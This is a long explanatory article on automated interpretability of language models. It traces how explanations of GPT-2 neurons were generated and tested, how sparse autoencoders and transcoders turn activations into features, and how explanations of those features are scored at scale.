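With a real neuron, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell a bad explainer from a neuron that cannot be explained. OpenAI's researchers therefore created 19 "neuron puzzles", sets of artificial activations with known explanations. Lee and colleagues describe one in which the imaginary neuron responds when someone replaces a key word in a common idiom with an unusual one. The replacement could be any unusual word, so the explainer has to infer which word was expected. Lee and colleagues' simpler prompt brought GPT-4's answers slightly closer to the correct ones, but with so few puzzles the improvement was barely statistically significant.

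Since neurons might be the wrong units, OpenAI also looked for directions in the same activation space that were easier to explain. The researchers started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and simulated its activations from the explanation. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them better. They repeated the process with a new explanation of the adjusted direction.

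Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions scored higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons that the original method had explained. The same explainer and simulator could therefore produce high scores when given something easy to describe.

This supports the idea that neurons are not the easiest units to explain, but it is weaker evidence about which units the model uses. The procedure adjusts each direction to fit its explanation, which partly accounts for the high scores. A layer with 6,400 neurons has so many possible directions that, for almost any simple property of text, such as whether the token is a comma, some of them will probably track it. A single well-explained direction may also account for very little of what the layer does. To replace neurons as the units of explanation,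 researchers would need a set of directions that together reproduce the layer's activity.

### Testing the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether high-scoring explanations are reliable. It used 300 neurons picked at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, the best-explained 0.6% of the model's neurons.

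They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. To test whether the neuron activates on all fitting text, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it activates on other text, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

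When a phrase fit the explanation, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The explanations covered only 50% of the test cases in which the neurons were active. Within this group, neurons with higher scores did no better. The test is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's correlation score depends mostly on strong activations. But the explanations also predicted activity where there was none.

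Huang and colleagues give an example of how such an explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, but the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that one of the five does, so the explanation will usually get a perfect score.

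Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should also activate on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

They then tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2's behaviour in the way their explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should change which year the model uses. In their example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher would then run the prompt again but give the neuron the activation it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001.

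Huang and colleagues did not find this kind of effect from changing a single neuron in any task they ran. They also changed groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the same broad concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The groups covered about 80,000 explanations, and each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. Choosing neurons by their explanation scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the effect was modest.

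Huang and colleagues took these results as a sign that individual neurons may be the wrong unit to explain, and some of their evidence does suggest that single neurons mix several concepts. Most of the unexpected activations came from text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own. Other errors look more like bad descriptions of neurons that respond to one concept. A neuron explained as "days of the week" often failed to activate on a day that did not follow the word "on", but it did activate on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". An explanation such as "a name after *on*" would have covered both kinds of error. Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes", responded just as strongly to big ones, so it may respond to the size of a change. At least six of 100 sampled explanations with unexpected activations involved opposites of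 this kind.

The weak causal effects do not require polysemantic neurons either. If 500 monosemantic neurons all respond only to years, and each adds a small part of the information, changing one of them will hardly affect the answer. A neuron's explanation also describes only the text that activates it. Two neurons that respond to numbers may have different effects on the model's later computation, and only one may matter for converting miles.

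For comparison, Huang and colleagues also ranked the neurons without using the explanations, by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences. This ranking had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, and it found neurons with far stronger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons, about 1,280 of them, accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The layer therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's explanations did not identify them.

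## 2022 to 2023: how a sparse autoencoder turns neurons into features

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions that together reconstruct a layer's activity, whereas OpenAI had searched for directions in GPT-2 one at a time. The autoencoder learns these directions from the activation vectors alone, and the explainer is used only afterwards.

### From images to language models

The method descends from research on vision. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied sparse coding, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary. An algorithm learns the dictionary from the images, favoring patterns that keep most of the weights at or near zero. On natural images it learned patterns much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to, such as small edges at a particular place and angle. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined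 dictionaries with more patterns than the images have dimensions. The patterns in such a dictionary have to overlap, but a sparse description uses only a few of them for each image.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a language model's activation vectors are sums of the same kind. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a simple autoencoder could recover the directions from such sums. They generated artificial vectors from 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five directions active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on the vectors alone, and it recovered almost all the directions, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, however, it reconstructed the vectors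 well from the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features, though they should have shared many, as they did on the artificial data. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough.

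Two teams got the method to work on language models in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer transformer.

### Encoding and decoding

Bricken and colleagues first ran the transformer on 40 million passages and saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the vectors and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them. For each vector **a**, the autoencoder computes

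**f** = ReLU(E(**a** − **c**) + **b**)

**a**′ = D**f** + **c**

The symbols mean the following:

- **a** is the layer's activation vector for one token, with n numbers (here 512).
- **f** lists the activations of the m features. The dictionary that the team studied most closely has 4,096.
- E is the encoder, a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Each row is one feature's input vector.
- **b** holds one bias per feature.
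- D is the decoder, with n rows and m columns. Column i is **d**ᵢ, the direction of feature i, and the columns together are the dictionary.
- **c** is a constant vector that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.
- **a**′ is the rebuilt activation vector.

Written out, the second equation is

**a**′ = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

This has the same form as the output of an MLP layer. A feature's input vector determines when it activates, like a neuron's key, and its direction determines what it adds, like a neuron's value.

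Training adjusts E, D, **b** and **c** to reduce the following loss, averaged over the training vectors:

L = ‖**a** − **a**′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ chosen by the researchers. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions must also keep a length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the description sparser.

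Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version that had no **c** and used the same weights for encoding and decoding. Training one of their autoencoders took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

### More features than neurons

Scott Alexander described this step as projecting the real neurons into simulated ones. In geometry, a projection usually goes from more dimensions to fewer and loses information. Under the superposition hypothesis, the language model does this when it compresses thousands of features into 512 neurons. The autoencoder has to recover those features from the 512 neurons' activations.

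Describing a vector of 512 numbers with 4,096 features means solving 512 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of features produce the same vector. Changing to 512 new axes would be much easier, because there would be only 512 unknowns and exactly one solution. Bricken and colleagues point out that only sparsity makes it possible to choose between the combinations of features.

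The pentagon network, which stores features A to E in two neurons, shows how this works. Suppose the neurons have the values 0.31 and 0.95. B with a weight of 1 produces these values, but so do A and C with weights of 1.62 each. Adding an equal amount of all five features to B also gives the same values, because the five directions cancel out. All these combinations have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty increases with the total weight, which is 1 for B alone and 3.24 for A and C together. B alone therefore has the lowest loss.

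The penalty also helps the autoencoder learn the right directions. Suppose it had learned a pentagon turned by 36 degrees, so that each true direction fell halfway between two learned ones. It could still rebuild every vector, but it would need two features with a total weight of 1.24 whenever one true feature was active at full strength. Turning the learned pentagon back would lower the loss.

Sometimes the sparsest answer is wrong. A and C together produce the same neuron values as a weaker B, so the penalty is lower for B. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, B alone is active 19 times as often as A and C alone. The method depends on features being rare, as superposition does.

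### Dead features and dictionary size

Training can also leave many features unused. If a feature's input to the ReLU is negative for every vector, its activation is always zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so training cannot improve it. Cunningham and colleagues had this problem especially with MLP layers. When a dictionary had twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were sometimes active enough to interpret, which left fewer usable features than neurons.

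Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling them. At four points in training, they identified the features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They gave each one the direction of an activation vector picked at random, with a probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on that vector. This favored vectors that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. They made the revived features' input vectors short so that the features would respond only weakly at first, but the loss still jumped after each resampling.

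Dead features become a bigger problem as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. To reduce this, they started training with matched encoder and decoder weights and added a second loss term. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) gives the formula for this term, which measures how well the dead features can reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Dead features therefore keep learning even though they are not part of the main reconstruction. With these changes, only 7% of features died in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4's residual stream.

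Nobody knows how many features a model has, so researchers have to choose the dictionary size without knowing the correct one. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features. The larger ones contained rarer features and split some broad features into narrower ones. The team looked for a single measure of success but did not find one, so it relied on reading the features, counting how often they activated, checking the reconstruction error and testing the method on artificial data.

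Some features that activate very rarely also seem to be artifacts of the training. In several of the dictionaries, a cluster of features each activated only about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of them made sense. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half the features belonged to a cluster of very rare ones, and that nearly all of these had the same input vector.

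Larger dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters. Even the 16 million features learned from GPT-4 left out a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real vectors with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

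Better reconstruction does not always mean better features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature, by having a direction for each vector. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. There is also no obvious best value for λ. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity increased, with no bend in the curve to suggest where to set it. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features.

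### A weak method on purpose

An autoencoder is a crude way to find a sparse description of a vector. Finding the best description is too hard at this scale, because there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 active features out of 4,096. Older dictionary-learning methods search for a good description over many steps for each vector, whereas the autoencoder estimates one with a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

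Bricken and colleagues tried several older methods before choosing the autoencoder. It could learn from billions of vectors, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot use, because the model's layers have to read features with simple operations and do not solve the sparse coding problem exactly. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is.

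They did make the encoder slightly more flexible than Cunningham and colleagues' by letting its weights differ from the decoder's. The input vectors for features with similar directions could then point further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish those features.

The team had hoped to avoid this by training language models without superposition. They expected such models to perform worse, but thought even a poor one would be useful for research. They gave up because the training objective of language models can reward mixed neurons even without superposition, as in the earlier four-word example.

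The autoencoder does not have the same incentive, because it trains on squared error. Suppose a single on-off unit has to rebuild four equally common vectors, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. If the unit marks one vector, it rebuilds that one perfectly, and the best guess for the other three has a squared error of ⅔ for each, so the average is 0.5. If it marks two, the error is ½ for every vector, which gives the same average. Since mixing does not lower the squared error, the sparsity penalty can favour clean units.

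### Replacing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also penalises how strongly they are active. If the true activation is 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. The penalty shrinks every activation in this way, including those of features that are certainly present.

Gao and colleagues therefore removed the penalty and used TopK, an activation function that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and researchers set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU with the L1 penalty, and the difference grew with the size of the dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and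 colleagues, 2026) describes TopK autoencoders as a common choice in recent work.

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated the text is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead uses JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each feature its own threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so the number of active features can vary between tokens.

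In the pentagon, when only B is active, the read-outs for A and C are 0.31 times as large as the one for B, and those for D and E are negative. The threshold helps with the false readings for A and C, and the table compares several ways of removing them.

| Rule | B at full strength: B | B at full strength: A and C | B at half strength: B | B at half strength: A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
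| ReLU with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| ReLU with weights 1.45 times as large and a bias of −0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A ReLU can remove the false readings only by lowering the true one too. Larger weights correct the true reading at full strength but not at half strength. TopK and JumpReLU give the right value in both cases, although JumpReLU would miss B below a strength of 0.35. TopK could not represent A and B together with k = 1, and with k = 2 it would let through a false reading of 0.31 whenever B was active alone.

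JumpReLU autoencoders train with a penalty on the number of active features, known as L0. Researchers wanted to use this penalty from the start, but it is hard to train with because, for almost any single vector, moving a threshold slightly does not change which features are active, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The average loss over many vectors does change, however, because some readings lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this change from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

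On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK at the same sparsity. Both produced a few features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Randomly chosen features from the two methods were about equally interpretable. The new activation functions mainly improved reconstruction.

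### Transcoders

None of these changes shows how an MLP layer computes its features. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature in the layer's input and another in its output, but the layer's neurons still lie between them. Most features involve many neurons. In Nanda's replication, 92% of the directions were spread over more than ten. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is in the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. A test on one sentence cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

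Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the whole MLP layer with a transcoder. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP layer's input **x** and learns to produce the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output, and z₁ to zₘ are its feature activations. If transcoders replace the MLP layers, the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer on the same token is

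zᵢ(**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ)

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream, and **e**ⱼ is the input vector of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product in brackets is fixed once training ends, so researchers can calculate the connection from the weights without running any examples.

They can connect features to individual tokens in the same way. For one feature in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the tokens with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Before seeing the feature activate on any text, the researchers could guess from these tokens that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

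They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the clearer connections did not make the features harder to interpret. But training compares only the outputs of the transcoder and the real layer. A transcoder could reach the same output by different steps, and its connections would then describe the transcoder better than the layer it replaces.

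### Explaining a feature in place of a neuron

A trained feature can take a neuron's place in automated interpretation with little change to the method. Researchers run the language model on a text, pass each token's activation vector through the encoder and record the feature's activation. This gives one number per token, as it would for a neuron, so the explainer receives the same kind of marked text.

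Cunningham and colleagues followed OpenAI's procedure closely, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 pieces of text, so their scores do not cover the rarest features.

Bricken and colleagues gave the explainer, Anthropic's Claude 2, a wider range of evidence. They showed it 49 examples: ten with the strongest activations, 24 from lower activation levels, five chosen at random, and ten with the feature's most strongly activating tokens in other contexts. They also showed it which next tokens the feature makes more likely. In a separate conversation, Claude then used the explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples, 20 of which had the top tokens in other contexts. An explanation such as "the word *the*" would therefore lose points if the feature responds to "the" only in writing about machine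 learning.

Such tests matter more for features than for neurons. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The broader explanation "stop" can still score highly under OpenAI's method. As dictionaries grow and features become more specific, overly broad explanations become harder to catch.

Simulation is also too expensive for large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five cheaper scores. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Intervention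 scoring tests whether an explanation fits what happens when researchers change the feature, and it can explain some features that the other scores miss.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used detection and fuzzing to score explanations of 540 features. Writing the explanations cost about $5, and scoring them cost about $45. At that rate, explaining and scoring the 16 million features in GPT-4's dictionary would cost about $1.5 million.

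Some later work simplifies the scoring further. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the text that most activates a feature and returns a description and a score together. The researchers checked its judgements against those of human annotators, but the score tests the description only on the examples used to write it. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) check more than this, because they test each description they propose against the feature's real activations and then revise it.

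## 2023 to 2024: are features easier to explain than neurons?

In the autumn of 2023, two teams tested the new method by comparing features with other units from the same model. Each team used the same explainer for both and scored the explanations by the same rules.

### Residual-stream features in a small model

Cunningham and colleagues ran their main comparison on Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two models, whose residual stream holds 512 numbers per token. They scored 150 features and 150 directions from each of four other sources. The first source was the default basis, which consists of the 512 coordinates. The second was random directions, which show what score a direction can get by chance. The third was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The fourth was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks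 for directions whose values do not follow a bell curve, for instance because they are usually near zero and occasionally large.

In the early layers, the features scored far higher than all four alternatives, but the gap narrowed in later layers. ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the features were hardly better than the alternatives.

Many explanations were still poor despite the higher average. The first five features in the dictionary for layer 1, in no particular order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. The explanation "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is no better than an unrelated description. The letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The feature with the highest score was described by GPT-4 as the number 5, with weaker activations on personal names and some nouns, so a good score does not guarantee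 that a feature has a single meaning.

The researchers checked whether something other than readability had raised the features' scores. A feature is active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active on everything to one side of zero, so they kept only the most active PCA and ICA directions on each token, matching the average number of active features. This closed only a small part of the gap. They also rescored the explanations on random text, leaving out the excerpts that activate each direction most. All the scores fell considerably, but the features stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

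When a dictionary had fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions, its features were about as easy to explain as those of larger dictionaries. This is compatible with superposition, because a small dictionary may contain the most useful of the model's many features. But it means that high explanation scores alone are not evidence that a model has more features than dimensions.

The larger problem is that the features were compared with the coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons. There was little reason to expect these coordinates to mean anything, and Cunningham and colleagues confirmed this when they found them no easier to explain than random directions. That the features were easier to explain than the coordinates is therefore weak evidence that they are easier to explain than neurons.

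An appendix to the paper compares features with MLP neurons, using dictionaries with as many features as neurons. Many features scored higher than the neurons, but the researchers called the result a mixed success because so many others died.

OpenAI had also found that explanation scores for neurons fall in later layers. Autoencoders may work less well in those layers, but scores may also fall because the explainer is given only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. For example, one feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M activates on text inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. That effect is easy to describe, but the activating tokens alone are a jumble of dates, acronyms and phrases.

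### Features and neurons from one layer

Bricken and colleagues compared the 4,096 features of their main dictionary with the 512 neurons they came from. They first excluded 168 features that never activated and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary.

One of the team, Adam Jermyn, then scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale had 14 points: up to 3 for Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the feature or neuron's effect on the next token fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. Jermyn scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, with each sample covering a narrow range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not come up with a hypothesis.

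Sampling by activation strength corrected a weakness in earlier studies, including the team's own work on SoLU, which had relied mainly on the strongest examples. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum on only 1% of the tokens that activate it. Its top 20 examples will probably all come from that 1%, while a random sample of 20 activating tokens would usually include none of them. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal steps and drew equally from each, so about half of their examples would come from the top half of the range.

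Features are also less specific when they are weakly active. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. When the feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic, but above an activation of 5 the share was 98%. Across all activations it was 81%. The researchers thought the weak activations might mean that a feature points in slightly the wrong direction. They cared more about strong activations because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the prediction grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Weak activations still matter for learning what a feature usually responds to, and sampling in equal steps of activation gives them much less weight than they have in ordinary text.

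A larger repeat of the comparison used Claude 2 to write explanations and predict activations from them. The predicted activations ranked tokens more accurately for features than for neurons. This test also relied heavily on text that activates the feature or neuron being tested, and the result depends on that choice of text.

The on-off units from the GPT-2 calculation show why. Suppose an explanation covers everything a unit responds to, but the simulator also predicts activity on one token in a thousand where there is none. On ordinary text the scores would be:

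| Share of tokens that activate the unit | Share predicted to be active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.30 |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.10 |

On ordinary text, a small error that barely affects the score for a frequently active neuron greatly lowers the score for a rarely active feature. If half of the test tokens activate the unit, the error has almost no effect on either score, but a description that is far too broad can also score well. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their scores to match ordinary text, many features dropped to nearly zero, while the neurons changed less. They regarded the reweighted scores as misleading, because a simulator can do well on a rare feature by almost always predicting zero. Neither the original nor the reweighted scores are a neutral measure of how well someone understands a unit.

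A separate test avoided this problem by checking whether explanations predict a unit's effects. Claude saw a unit's explanation and 100 tokens, half of them random and half among those that the unit makes most likely to come next, and had to judge which ones the unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. If Claude knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 48% of the answers for features and 16% for neurons.

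The autoencoder's training doesn't use a feature's effects on the model's output, so it doesn't optimise those effects to match the activations. The 74% is therefore better evidence than another activation score would be. The test suits a one-layer model unusually well because the MLP layer feeds almost directly into the prediction. A feature early in a deep model may act mainly on later layers and promote no recognisable words.

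### Three features and their nearest neurons

To illustrate these averages, the table pairs each of three features from the one-layer model with a neuron close to it. Base64 encodes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols, and the result looks like a long random string.

| Feature | What activates it | Neuron | What the neuron responds to | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
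| 2663 | The word "God" | 407 | Mainly non-English text, some HTML tags | – |
| 2357 | Base64 strings | 470 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | 0.18 |
| 416 | Hebrew script | 489 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.10 |

The neuron for "God", from Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, contributes most to the feature's direction. For the other two, Bricken and colleagues chose the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's. They found this more reliable because, in earlier experiments, the largest contributor sometimes looked nothing like the feature even though another neuron resembled it.

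The Hebrew feature is the clearest example of a feature that a study of neurons would miss. The team searched for any neuron with Hebrew characters among its top examples and found none. Neuron 489 is also the closest match for the Arabic feature. The Arabic feature's direction draws on 27 neurons with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest weights are negative, so no single neuron represents it. The researchers noted that languages are good candidates for superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

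A low correlation with a rare feature mostly reflects how much else the neuron responds to, so a correlation of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron has little to do with Hebrew. Suppose Hebrew makes up one token in a thousand, and a neuron activates on every Hebrew token and on 10% of tokens overall. Its correlation with a perfect Hebrew detector would be just under 0.1.

It also doesn't show whether the rest has anything in common. "Text in other languages" and "code and web markup" are both categories that people use, and the second covers most of what activates neuron 470. A description of either neuron could be broad and still correct. So could the summary of neuron 407 that Alexander dismissed, because an accurate summary would leave out "God" if it accounts for a tiny part of the neuron's activity.

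The features are not perfect detectors either. Bricken and colleagues wrote simple programs to recognise each kind of text and compared their results with the features' activations. The correlation was 0.38 for base64, 0.55 for Hebrew, 0.74 for Arabic and 0.80 for DNA sequences. The correlations fell short partly because the base64 program also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and partly because the dictionary divides Hebrew between the feature tested and another that activates on the first half of split characters. The team also chose these examples because a program can recognise them, and most features are harder to check.

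Features did recur more reliably than neurons. The team trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and looked for the closest match in it to each feature and neuron in the first. The median correlation between matches was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features were not specific to one training run, although the test was easy because the two models shared a design and training text.

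### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied autoencoders to the residual stream halfway through a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, according to a later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Some responded both to instances of a thing and to abstract discussion of it.

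This showed that readable features are not limited to toy models. It is less direct evidence about how features compare with neurons. A residual-stream feature can combine the outputs of every earlier layer, so the dictionary does not replace any single layer of neurons. The baseline neurons have to come from MLP layers elsewhere in the model, so a difference in scores reflects where in the model the features and neurons come from, as well as the method.

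Feature names could still be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". The name fits the text that activates the feature most strongly, but most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. Anyone using such a feature to monitor a model would need to know how strong an activation has to be before the name applies.

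### Scoring explanations by the million

Dictionaries this large had too many features for anyone to read the explanations one by one, and simulating each feature token by token took too much compute. Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline to explain features and score the explanations at this scale, and tested it on autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The pipeline runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text and records when each feature is active. For each feature, it then shows about 40 passages of 32 tokens to an explainer, usually Llama 3.1 70B. The passages come from the whole range of activation strengths, and each has the activating words between markers and their strengths listed below.

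An explanation can change depending on which passages the explainer sees. One Gemma feature seemed to stand for buffers, things that separate or protect, in the passages that activated it most strongly. A wider sample included buffets, Civil War buffs and the television heroine Buffy, and the explainer then mentioned buffs and Buffy as well as buffers. This second explanation separated activating from non-activating passages with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the explanation based on the strongest activations alone.

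For another feature, the top examples gave the better explanation. Given those examples, the explainer produced an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 89%. Given the random sample, it produced a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely above chance. On average, though, sampling the whole range helped a little.

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation of a feature as a classifier, which should separate text that activates the feature from text that does not. Four of their five scores test this separation in different ways, and the fifth tests the feature's effects.

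| Score | What the scoring model works with | What a good explanation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The explanation and a few whole passages | The model picks out the passages that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and passages with some words marked | The model can tell whether the marked words are the activating ones |
| Surprisal | A passage, read after the explanation or after a generic description | The explanation makes activating passages easier to predict, and has less effect on others |
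| Embedding | Vectors that represent the meaning of the explanation and of each passage | Activating passages lie closer to the explanation than other passages do |
| Intervention | Text that the studied model writes while researchers change the feature | The text makes the explanation more likely than ordinary output does |

A feature might be explained as words for American football positions, especially the tight end. In detection, the scoring model should accept a passage about a tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, both passages might be about football, and the model should accept the one with "tight end" marked and reject the one with "about" marked. An explanation that gives only the general topic can therefore do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

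The intervention score has a simple form. If z is the explanation, it is

S = average of log p(z | text written with the change) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

The probabilities come from the scoring model. Researchers have to compare features using changes of equal strength, measured by how far each change shifts the studied model's predictions. Otherwise the most extreme changes would score best, because a model that repeats one word is easy to describe. One Gemma feature makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6, where chance is 0.5. Many features that did badly on the other scores did better on this one, but Paulo and colleagues compared features only with random directions, so this test doesn't show whether features are easier to explain than neurons.

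The scores rank features differently. Across 600 features, the correlation with OpenAI's simulation score was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.33 for embedding and 0.20 for surprisal. It is therefore risky to call one unit "more interpretable" than another without naming the test.

They also share a weakness of OpenAI's score. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random passages rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, had tried a harder test in an earlier version, in which a model read an explanation and wrote ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate it. In the same trials, the scoring model could recognise correctly marked passages in fuzzing but not wrongly marked ones.

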